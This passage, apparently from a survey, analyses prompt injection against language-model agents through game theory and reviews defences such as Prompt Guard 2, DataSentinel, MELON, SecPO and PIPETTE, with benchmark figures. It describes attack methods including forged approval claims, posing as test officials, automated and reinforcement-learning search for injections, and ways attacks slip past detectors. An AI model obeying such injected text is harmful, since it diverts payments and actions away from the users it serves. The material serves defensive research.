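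A claimant's message can carry information when his interests partly coincide with those of the agent deciding the claim. Suppose the correct refund is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the claimant wants b more than the correct amount. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium he reveals only which of several ranges the correct amount falls in, and each range is 4b wider than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice, tabulates these ranges. There are seven when b is 0.01 and only two when b is 0.12, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. When b is 0.25 or more the message carries no information, so the agent learns nothing from a claimant who wants far more than he is owed, such as a thief.

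A sender who can succeed in more than one way is an exception. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the truth can gain credibility by making his self-serving information less precise. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. He can credibly tell the buyer which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who puts two product listings in front of a shopping agent is in the same position. The buyer also gains, so this barely counts as an attack.

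Cheap talk describes the attacker in prompt injection well, because sending emails costs almost nothing and he wants the payment whether or not what he writes is true. *Truthful AI Advisors* argues that the model also suits language-model advisers, because they usually write after seeing the relevant input and can't commit to a policy that others could verify. Both conditions also hold for someone writing a fraudulent email.

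The argument fits the receiver less well because it requires an agent that knows it is dealing with an attacker and draws the right conclusion. People often fail to do this. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human receivers believed biased messages too readily even though they knew the sender's incentives. In other experiments, receivers gave messages too little weight.

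### Bayesian persuasion and its ceiling

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender more power because he commits to a disclosure rule before learning the state, and the receiver knows the rule. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full result.

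The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

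The general ceiling follows from the rule that beliefs must average to the prior. Let μ be the prior, p the receiver's threshold and q the probability that it acts. Whenever it acts, its belief is at least p, and otherwise its belief is at least 0. Therefore

μ ≥ q · p + (1 − q) · 0, so q ≤ μ/p.

The sender reaches this ceiling by always sending the favourable message when the claim is true and, when it is false, sending it just often enough to leave the receiver exactly at its threshold. The receiver then acts wrongly in a share μ/p − μ of cases. For the refund agent, the ceiling is 0.3/0.9, or one third.

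| Prior | Threshold | Highest share of cases in which the receiver acts | Share in which it acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 99% | 30.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

A cautious threshold thus removes most of the harm. In the refund case, the agent pays 30 genuine claims and 3.3 false ones out of every 100. Each false payment costs nine times what a genuine one gains, so the net result is zero, as it would be if the agent never paid anyone. The prosecutor's judge also gains nothing from the investigation, since she decides 70% of cases correctly with or without it.

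An injection attacker has no legal duty to report honestly, so he lacks the prosecutor's power to commit. With these numbers, he obtains no payments by cheap talk but would obtain one third if he could commit. The ceiling therefore overstates what he can obtain, as long as the receiver's beliefs are right.

*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) shows when a sender can do without a formal commitment. It calls a disclosure rule credible if the sender can't profit by tampering with his messages while keeping their overall frequencies the same. Every rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. For example, a sender who cares only about how often the receiver acts gains nothing by swapping messages without changing their frequencies. The perfect illusory attack also kept message frequencies the same, but it was profitable because the attacker wanted the victim to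 choose wrongly. A refund fraudster can likewise profit by replacing a genuine claim with his own false one. The number of claimed approvals stays the same, so counting messages doesn't hold him to a disclosure rule.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who repeats a test and discloses one genuine result of her choice. A suitably designed test can give her the full persuasion payoff. An attacker who can't forge records but can choose which genuine ones an agent finds has a similar opportunity.

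The only fact about the agent needed to derive the ceiling is that at least 90% of the claims it pays are genuine. The ceiling therefore applies to any agent that maintains this rate under attack, whether or not it reasons by Bayes's rule. The attacker aims to push the rate below 90%, and one way to do this is to change the agent's starting point.

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing, which is wording, such as a slogan, that the sender chooses before learning the state and that shifts the receiver's prior without giving evidence. If friendly, official-sounding wording makes the refund agent start at 60% when the true share of genuine claims is 30%, the sender can send the favourable message for one false claim in six, up from one in 21. The agent still believes that a claim with this message is 90% likely to be genuine. It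 pays 42% of all claims, and 28% of its payments are wrong. If the wording raises the prior to 90%, the agent pays every claim without any evidence.

Dütting and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal framing for a fixed disclosure rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is little protection in practice, because an attacker needs only wording that works. Dütting and colleagues themselves used language models to search for effective slogans in an advertising example.

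### Honest and hostile senders in one inbox

Both models so far have a single sender whose motives the receiver knows. But most mail in an inbox comes from honest senders, and an agent that ignored all claims because some come from attackers would be useless.

Suppose 90 employees a day send genuine refund claims, and fraudsters can send false ones with identical wording. If there are fewer than ten false claims, more than 90% of claims are genuine, so the agent pays them all, which attracts more fraudsters. If there are more than ten, the agent pays none and fraudsters give up. The number of false claims settles at ten, where each claim has a 90% chance of being genuine and the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing.

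The agent must then pay just often enough for fraudsters to break even on average. If a false claim costs $1 to send and brings in $500 when it succeeds, the agent pays one claim in 500. It can't tell honest claims from false ones, so only one honest employee gets a refund every five or six days. The honest employees bear the cost, since the company is no worse off than if it never paid. Raising the cost of a false claim to $50 would help them, because the agent would then pay one claim in ten.

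A real company would send doubtful claims to a person instead of choosing at random which to refund. Reviewing them would take up that person's time and make employees wait. The calculation also assumes that fraudsters respond quickly to the agent's behaviour and that the agent knows how many fraudsters there are.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a related mixture. A sender announces an official reporting rule, and the message follows that rule with probability χ. Otherwise the sender chooses the message himself, and the receiver can't see which happened. The model is Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1 and cheap talk when χ = 0.

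In the model, a slight increase in the attacker's control can stop the agent from paying any claims. Suppose a travel desk checks every approval and reports honestly, except when an attacker has taken over its messages and always confirms the approval. If the attacker controls 1 in 21 reports (4.8%), a confirmed claim is exactly 90% likely to be genuine, just enough for the agent to pay it, and one third of all claims are paid. If the attacker controls slightly more, the agent has no reason to pay any claim, including genuine ones that the desk checked. A rational agent would need a fairly exact estimate of how often attackers control its sources, and few companies have one.

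Lower credibility can also benefit the receiver. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a government commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. If the bank is fully independent, the report is vague enough that the firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as with no report. If the government can interfere one time in three, the firm will believe the report only if the government commissions a fully honest one, and the firm earns 1/3. If the government can interfere more often, the report becomes useless and the firm's profit returns to 1/4. The receiver benefits only when the sender responds to distrust by improving the official report. Injection attackers don't write the official reports, so the abrupt loss of credibility is more relevant to agents.

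### What an agent can guarantee by ignoring a channel

In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. For a deployed agent, the defender is normally the leader, even though the agent acts after receiving the attacker's message. The defender chooses the model and its filters before the message arrives, and the attacker can often test the message on them before sending it. A good rule for the agent therefore does well against the attacker's best response to it.

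In the one-step example from the last section, one state is worth 2 and occurs one third of the time, and the other is worth 1/2 and occurs two thirds of the time. The table gives the average return of three rules under four kinds of attacker behaviour. In the last column, the attacker shows state 1 in one third of runs, regardless of the true state.

| Agent's rule | No attack | Always shows the wrong state | Perfect illusory attack | Shows a random state |
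|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 4/9 |
| Assume the opposite | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/9 |
| Ignore it and act for state 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A victim that knows it faces the perfect illusory attack can earn 5/6. When it sees state 1, the true state must be 2. When it sees state 2, the two states are equally likely, so it should bet on the more valuable one. Although the attack badly harms a trusting victim, it leaves an informed victim better off than having no observation.

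An attacker who expects an informed victim should show a random state. The observation then carries no information, so no rule earns the agent more than 2/3. The agent can guarantee itself 2/3 by ignoring the observation, so 2/3 is the value of the zero-sum game, meaning that neither side can improve on it if the other plays well. The random display also preserves the honest frequencies, so it is as undetectable as the attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues describe. *Illusory Attacks* sets up its problem as a zero-sum game in which both sides know that attacks occur, but treats the full game as too hard to solve for tasks with many steps.

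An attack through a channel therefore cannot push an agent below its no-information payoff if the agent ignores the channel, or if it knows the attacker's policy and responds optimally. An agent that reads the channel and guesses wrongly about the attacker can do worse, as the 1/6 in the table shows.

When attacks are rare and losses are moderate, the right policy can be to trust the channel rather than ignore it, and accept that some attacks will succeed. If attacks occur in a share x of runs and the attacker always shows the wrong state, a trusting agent earns 1 − x on average, which exceeds 2/3 when x is below 1/3. A single loss large enough to ruin the user would change this calculation.

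The floor is also less useful to a language agent than to a player in a two-state game. An email assistant that ignores all email does none of its work, so its no-information payoff may be close to zero. A language model also can't reliably ignore text already in its context, so a message is certain to have no influence only if the surrounding software keeps it from the model.

### Stackelberg models of attacks on language models

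Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, cite indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that motivate their model. They first ask whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing weaknesses will eventually finish. Suppose there are N possible attacks, testing finds each unrepaired attack with probability at least ε in every round, every repair works, and later updates don't undo it. Then the probability that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

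N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

If there are a million possible attacks and the defender has a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,700 rounds are enough to find them all with 95% probability. If the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because agents read longer texts or get new tools, the defender still repairs each particular attack eventually, but at any given time at least one may still be open, which is enough for an attacker to succeed.

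In the game that follows, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses before an attack and on repairing damage after one. The attacker then decides how hard to search. The defender's best choice is to pay for both, one or neither, depending on the costs. In Majumdar and Chavan's simulations, faster repair could shorten the time a system stayed compromised without making compromise less likely. Faster repair therefore helps against an attacker who needs continued access, but does little against one who wants a single irreversible payment.

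The assumption that every repair works is also questionable for injection. A defender can block an odd command without much loss, but blocking a false claim of approval that is worded exactly like a true one also blocks honest employees, and the model leaves out that loss.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) has a similar gap. It studies jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its own safety rules. The defender loses 1 if the jailbreak succeeds and 0 otherwise, whether the conversation ends normally or the defender blocks it. A defender who blocks every conversation therefore gets the best possible score.

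Han and Zhu can't compute an equilibrium over all possible prompts, so they compute a local one. Their defence simulates an attacker who tries variations close to the current conversation, and it blocks the regions where these succeed. They call the situation stable when the average success rate of variations is at most a small fraction ε. This is a weak standard against a persistent attacker. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success.

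*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026) applies the leader-follower idea to prompt injection. Three different language models answer each query, and a controller selects one answer. It favors answers that are supported by earlier validated claims, are consistent with the other models' answers, and keep the conversation close to its validated content. Only the selected answer enters the lasting memory. If the content drifts too far, the controller returns to an earlier checkpoint. In a 500-turn test with an adaptive attacker, no injection succeeded at the level of the controller, and the controller restored a checkpoint in 0.4% of turns.

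Even if each of the 500 turns had contained an independent attack, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%. The checks are also less suited to attacks that contradict nothing in memory. All three models could accept an invented approval of this kind, and their agreement would then count in its favour.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) reverses the order in its application to spearphishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim). The sender moves first, and a recipient run by a language model then judges the message using a prompt designed to diagnose fraud. This order matches how the recipient sees a single exchange. But if the diagnostic prompt is the same every time, the sender can practise against it, and the defender has again moved first. The next section covers DataSentinel, a detector whose developers train it against a simulated attacker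 of this kind.

### How language models play these games

Researchers have had language models play both sender and receiver, and the results are evidence about whether the lower and upper bounds hold for real systems.

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of the floor. In one of its four games, two players negotiate over how to split 100 units, and each has a private cost of 30. A player who accepts a share of 50 earns 20, and one who refuses every offer earns 0. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most. The researchers gave the search only the attacker's earnings, with no examples of prompt injection. They then played the best version 20 times against each of six models.

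| Model under attack | Attacker's average before the search | Attacker's average after it | Model's average under attack | Model's average with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |

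All six models earned less than they would have by refusing every offer, and a rational receiver would never earn less than that. The two players' earnings add up to 40 whenever they reach a deal, so the averages imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in 13 of the 20 games and refused in the other seven. The other five models accepted every time.

The successful messages mostly looked like negotiation. Some misstated how the game was scored, so that a bad offer looked generous. In other games, the attacker posed as a test official or invented a technical fault that called for a quick decision. These were false claims about the rules, and the target models had the correct rules in their instructions.

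The last column shows results after a simple repair. Wang, Politi and colleagues had each model summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, then added the list to its instructions. Every model then averaged a positive score against the same attacker. In preliminary tests against a new search, the repaired models also did well in most settings, but a minority of settings needed further rounds of repair. A model can learn which claims to disregard in a game with fixed rules and a known score, but an email assistant has no such score and often doesn't find out whether a claim was true.

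Experiments on persuasion show a related weakness. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has language models play courtroom, recommendation-letter and law-enforcement games in ordinary language, and reproduces the results of the classical theory. However, it writes the sender's commitment into the receiver's prompt, which gives the receiver a good reason to believe it, and an attacker's victim has no such reason.

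He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, removed this support. Their persuader only describes how honest it is, for instance by giving a percentage for how often it would lie about a bad product. It then does the receiver's arithmetic and concludes that accepting is the best choice. When GPT-5 was the persuader and had the relevant probabilities and payoffs, the receiving models accepted 98% of the time, compared with 63% for simple persuasion and 61% for a version with stronger rhetoric. In theory, describing its own honesty should have gained the persuader nothing, because such a statement is also cheap talk.

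He and colleagues count acceptances but don't report how many were mistakes, and some of the offers may have been worth accepting. The comparison still shows that an unverifiable description of the sender's honesty can greatly change how often language models accept. When both sides had to infer the probabilities and payoffs from the story, small receiving models tended to accept almost anything, while large ones rejected the simpler forms of persuasion more often.

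A sender can also learn to persuade a particular model by practising on it. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models as senders in debates on contested claims. The receiver was another language model, which was not trained, and the sender was rewarded according to how far it moved the receiver's stated opinion. After training, a sender with 3 billion parameters was about as persuasive as much larger models. To check that the receiver was a reasonable stand-in for a person, 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts, and its changes of opinion were generally sensible in direction and size.

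In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's rule. In prompt injection, the attacker usually knows the agent's rule or can learn it by experiment, while the agent knows nothing about the attacker's. If one message in 100 would succeed, an attacker who tests 300 independent candidates on a private copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker then needs to send only that message, so the company under attack never sees the failures that would have warned it. The attacker may not need a copy of the same agent, because Cheng and You's trained senders were also more persuasive with receiving models they had not been trained with.

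## The case for detectors and adversarial training

Many researchers expect defences against prompt injection to improve as spam filters and virus scanners have. Those tools miss some attacks, but people use them because each improvement lowers the share that gets through. An injection has to change what the agent does, so it should leave a trace in the text or in the agent's behaviour. Developers can train a detector to find such traces, or train the agent's own model to ignore injections and continue the user's task.

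*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) compares Meta's open-source defence toolkit to Snort, a program that scans network traffic for signs of intrusion and lets its users share new detection rules. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia et al., 2025) notes that over a decade of research on adversarial attacks has shown how hard it is to make any model perfectly robust, so it argues for using a detector alongside a partly robust model.

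Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web reused a small set of templates. They suit this approach because a detector can easily learn repeated wording. However, a search for known phrases would have missed injections with less familiar wording.

Even an imperfect defence reduces the attacker's income. The fraudster in the last section paid $1 per false claim and gained $500 when one succeeded. If a defence cuts his success rate from 20% to 2%, his average profit per claim falls from $99 to $9. The defence greatly reduces the damage, but sending false claims is still profitable.

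### AgentDojo

Most of the results below come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated workplace for testing agents. It has 97 user tasks across office work, banking, travel and team chat. The original version combined these with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases, and the current one has 949. In each test, as described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the tester inserts an injection where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether, for example, money has moved.

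AgentDojo measures the agent's usefulness as well as the attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present. Both matter because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero.

The usual attacks are fixed templates written before the test. The strongest is worded as an important message and uses the names of the user and the model. A low success rate for such templates is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps rewriting the injection to get past it, a case covered in a later section. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of their 37 attack papers used automated search to find injections, while defences and benchmarks relied mainly on hand-written templates.

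### Classifying the text

A text classifier scores each observation before it reaches the agent, and the software discards any text that scores above a threshold. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, is a small language model with 86 million parameters. Meta trained it on ordinary web text and prompts, as well as known attacks, synthetic attacks, and attacks that testers had found against earlier versions. It scores a passage of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) in about 92 milliseconds.

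The first Prompt Guard was designed to flag any text that might divert an agent from its goal. It had no access to the user's goal, so it flagged far too many harmless texts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it missed almost no attacks but flagged 60% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore limited the second version to explicit techniques, such as cancelling earlier instructions or imitating the formatting of a system prompt. At a 1% false alarm rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English attacks from outside its training data, compared with 21.2% for the first version. The test set contained the same explicit techniques, so the 97.5% doesn't apply to attacks that use polite requests or false claims.

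Chennabasappa and colleagues measured their detectors' effect on agents by applying them to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. They counted any flagged attack as stopped and any flagged clean task as failed. They also tested AlignmentCheck, in which a larger language model checks the agent's reasoning and tool calls for departures from the user's request.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
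|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Combining Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck helped, but less than it would have if their misses were independent. Prompt Guard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that had succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. With independent misses, the combination would have let through 7%, for an attack success rate of about 1.2%. The actual rate was higher, so some attacks tend to get past both. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that these runs covered a narrow class of attack.

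### Training a detector against an attacker

DataSentinel builds on an older test that uses a secret key. The defender tells a separate detection model to repeat the key, a random string, and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model. The test can miss an injection because an ordinary model may still repeat the key, so Liu and colleagues train the detection model to be easier to divert than the agent it protects.

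They set this up as a game. Let g be the detection model, f the agent's model, k the key, x a clean text and x′ an altered one. The loss ℓ(k, g(x)) is small when g repeats the key after reading x, and ℓ(y, f(x′)) is small when f produces the output y that the attacker wants. The simulated attacker chooses x′ to maximise

−ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α · ℓ(y, f(x′)),

which rewards him for escaping detection and for controlling the agent. The defender adjusts g to minimise the average of

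−ℓ(k, g(x′)) + β · ℓ(k, g(x)),

so that g loses the key after attacked texts and repeats it after clean ones. The constants α and β set the balance between the two aims on each side.

Nobody can solve this exactly for all possible texts, so training alternates between attack and defense. In each round, a search improves a string that joins the clean text to the injected task, then the defender updates g against the result. Three rounds were enough and took about three hours on one GPU.

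Liu and colleagues tested seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarising, against nine kinds of attack. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks and raised one false alarm on 700 clean texts. Without this training, the key test had false-alarm rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of the optimised attacks. Against most attackers who knew how DataSentinel worked but didn't know the key, it missed at most 6% of attacks.

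The exception was when the user's task and the attacker's task were of the same kind. When both were sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a text is positive or negative, DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks. The attacker doesn't need an instruction in this case, because misleading data can produce the answer he wants. The invented refund approval works in much the same way.

### Running the agent without the user's task

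*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of an injection in the agent's behaviour. An agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. Once an injection has taken control of the agent, the action depends almost entirely on the text the agent has read, so removing the user's task should barely change it.

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the material and carrying out any instructions in it. This run produces tool calls only if the material prompts them. MELON stores these calls because, in the normal run, the agent may finish the user's work before it turns to the attacker's. If a call the agent proposes in the normal run is similar enough to a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call is executed.

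On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attack templates from 16.1% to 0.24%, and the strongest template's rate from 51% to 0.95%. Benign utility fell from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 clean tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks. They may be right, but the user had authorised the work and the agent didn't do it. A refund assistant would have the same problem with every honest request, since each one asks it to make a payment.

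Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got through. In 48 of them, the attacker aimed to influence what the agent told the user, for example by having it recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it couldn't catch these.

A theoretical version averages similarity scores over n neutral tasks and keeps the false-alarm and missed-attack rates each below exp(−2nd²), where d is the gap between the alarm threshold and the average score. With 100 tasks and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 0.0003. The bound requires errors to be independent across runs, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same text every time. Even one extra run roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

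### Teaching the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the agent's own model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version of the hierarchy had three levels, and GPT-3.5 was trained on artificial conflicts between them. The newer paper uses five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

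*When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn a similar ranking by accident from ordinary training data. In recorded conversations, models almost always obey the system prompt, so a model trained on those conversations learns to give the system prompt more weight. But a general ranking still lets many injections through. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has a built-in instruction hierarchy, but fixed injections still succeeded against it in 47% of the AgentDojo cases in the PIPETTE study described below.

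*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains a model specifically against injection by showing it two answers to an attacked text and teaching it to prefer the one that serves the user. This reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) generates the training examples automatically. It inserts the instruction from one exercise at a varying position in another ordinary exercise, such as a text to summarise. The model's own answer to the clean exercise becomes the preferred answer, y⁺, and its answer to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected one, y⁻.

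With x′ for the attacked text, π for the model in training and π₀ for the original model, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x′)/π₀(y⁺|x′)] − β log [π(y⁻|x′)/π₀(y⁻|x′)] ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely, compared with the original model. Researchers call this method direct preference optimisation.

The comparison with π₀ is meant to preserve the model's other abilities, but Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecPO* that it also keeps the model close to the original's behaviour on attacked texts, where the original obeys the attacker. An ideal model would respond to the attacked text x′ exactly as the original responds to the clean text x. SecPO therefore replaces π₀(y|x′) with π₀(y|x) in both fractions. This gives more weight to examples in which the injection strongly influenced the original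 model.

The second change was to train on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposed eight versions of the injection, another judged how well each worked on the model in training, and the best went into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trained on the strongest version. Chen and colleagues ran this search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the resulting attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, with these results:

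| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack succeeds | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, attack succeeds within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTap, fixed attack succeeds | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The 800-attempt test covered 80 cases, so 8.8% is seven cases. Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well as SecPO against AgentDojo's fixed attack but hardly helped against a persistent attacker. SecPO's improvement is the best evidence here that training can reduce attack success rates without making the agent less useful, especially as the training examples contained no agent tasks. The SecPO model also resisted many injections that resembled the user's task. In one medical case, the injected text asked for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the model gave the correct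 one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign.

Chen and colleagues assume that the software marks untrusted text for the model. They also exclude tasks in which the agent should follow instructions in that text. That exclusion covers much of a refund assistant's work, since its job is to handle emailed requests.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

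Adversarial training needs successful attacks, and a developer might expect more of them to produce a stronger agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it when the agent under attack obeys an injection.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then tested both copies with three attack methods that had not been used to train either one. The test used 40 hard AgentDojo cases, in all of which fixed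 attacks had succeeded against the original model.

The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack. The most successful of the three attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases against it, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with imitation training, in which the model copies recorded good behaviour. The table gives the success rate of the best attack in each setting, including training on attacks from their own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

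| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The first row compares 11 hijacked cases with 19. If the two sets of 40 were independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In the other rows, the RL-Hammer and PISmith results differ by only one or two cases. These results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

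He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools kept reusing the same tricks. Once a tool finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn further rewards by using it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but only in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, concludes that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, customers should ask how many were really different.

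PIPETTE-Red instead rewards new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. Another language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new injection, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacking model's extra reward is

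success × (1 − explained share),

where success is 1 or 0. A working injection that known strategies explain at 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and one that they explain at 0.2 earns 0.8. PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies, so returning to an earlier trick earns little.

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings. But PIPETTE-Red also collected more successful injections than either of the other methods and sampled tasks differently. He et al. acknowledge that the variety of the attacks may not be the only cause of the improvement.

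PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. Agents trained on attacks often abandon a task when its data look suspicious. A PIPETTE agent makes two checks in its written reasoning before each action. It looks for instructions in the latest observation, then checks that each planned tool call serves a goal the user has authorised. The observation may supply facts for that goal but can't authorise a new one. An invented refund approval could still pass both checks, because it contains no instruction and the user asked the agent to handle refunds.

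Training rewards the agent for correct checks as well as good outcomes. It also gives feedback on individual words of the agent's output, based on whether they are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection or to obey it. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 clean AgentDojo tasks, up from 60.

He and colleagues ran several other defences on the same model. The table averages five fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases.

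| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

DataSentinel did much worse in this comparison than on the short texts in its own tests. Prompt Guard 2 blocked every attack that used two of the templates but let through 31% of attacks that imitated tool definitions. It also discards the whole flagged observation, including facts the agent needs, so the agent often can't complete the user's task even when the attack is blocked. PIPETTE had some advantage because the benchmark it trained on extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools and attack goals.

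A filter's effect on clean tasks also varies between agents. PIGuard, another text classifier, did no harm to clean tasks in this test. But *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard reduced the share of clean tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The fixed attack already succeeded less than 10% of the time against that model without a filter, so PIGuard had little risk to remove.

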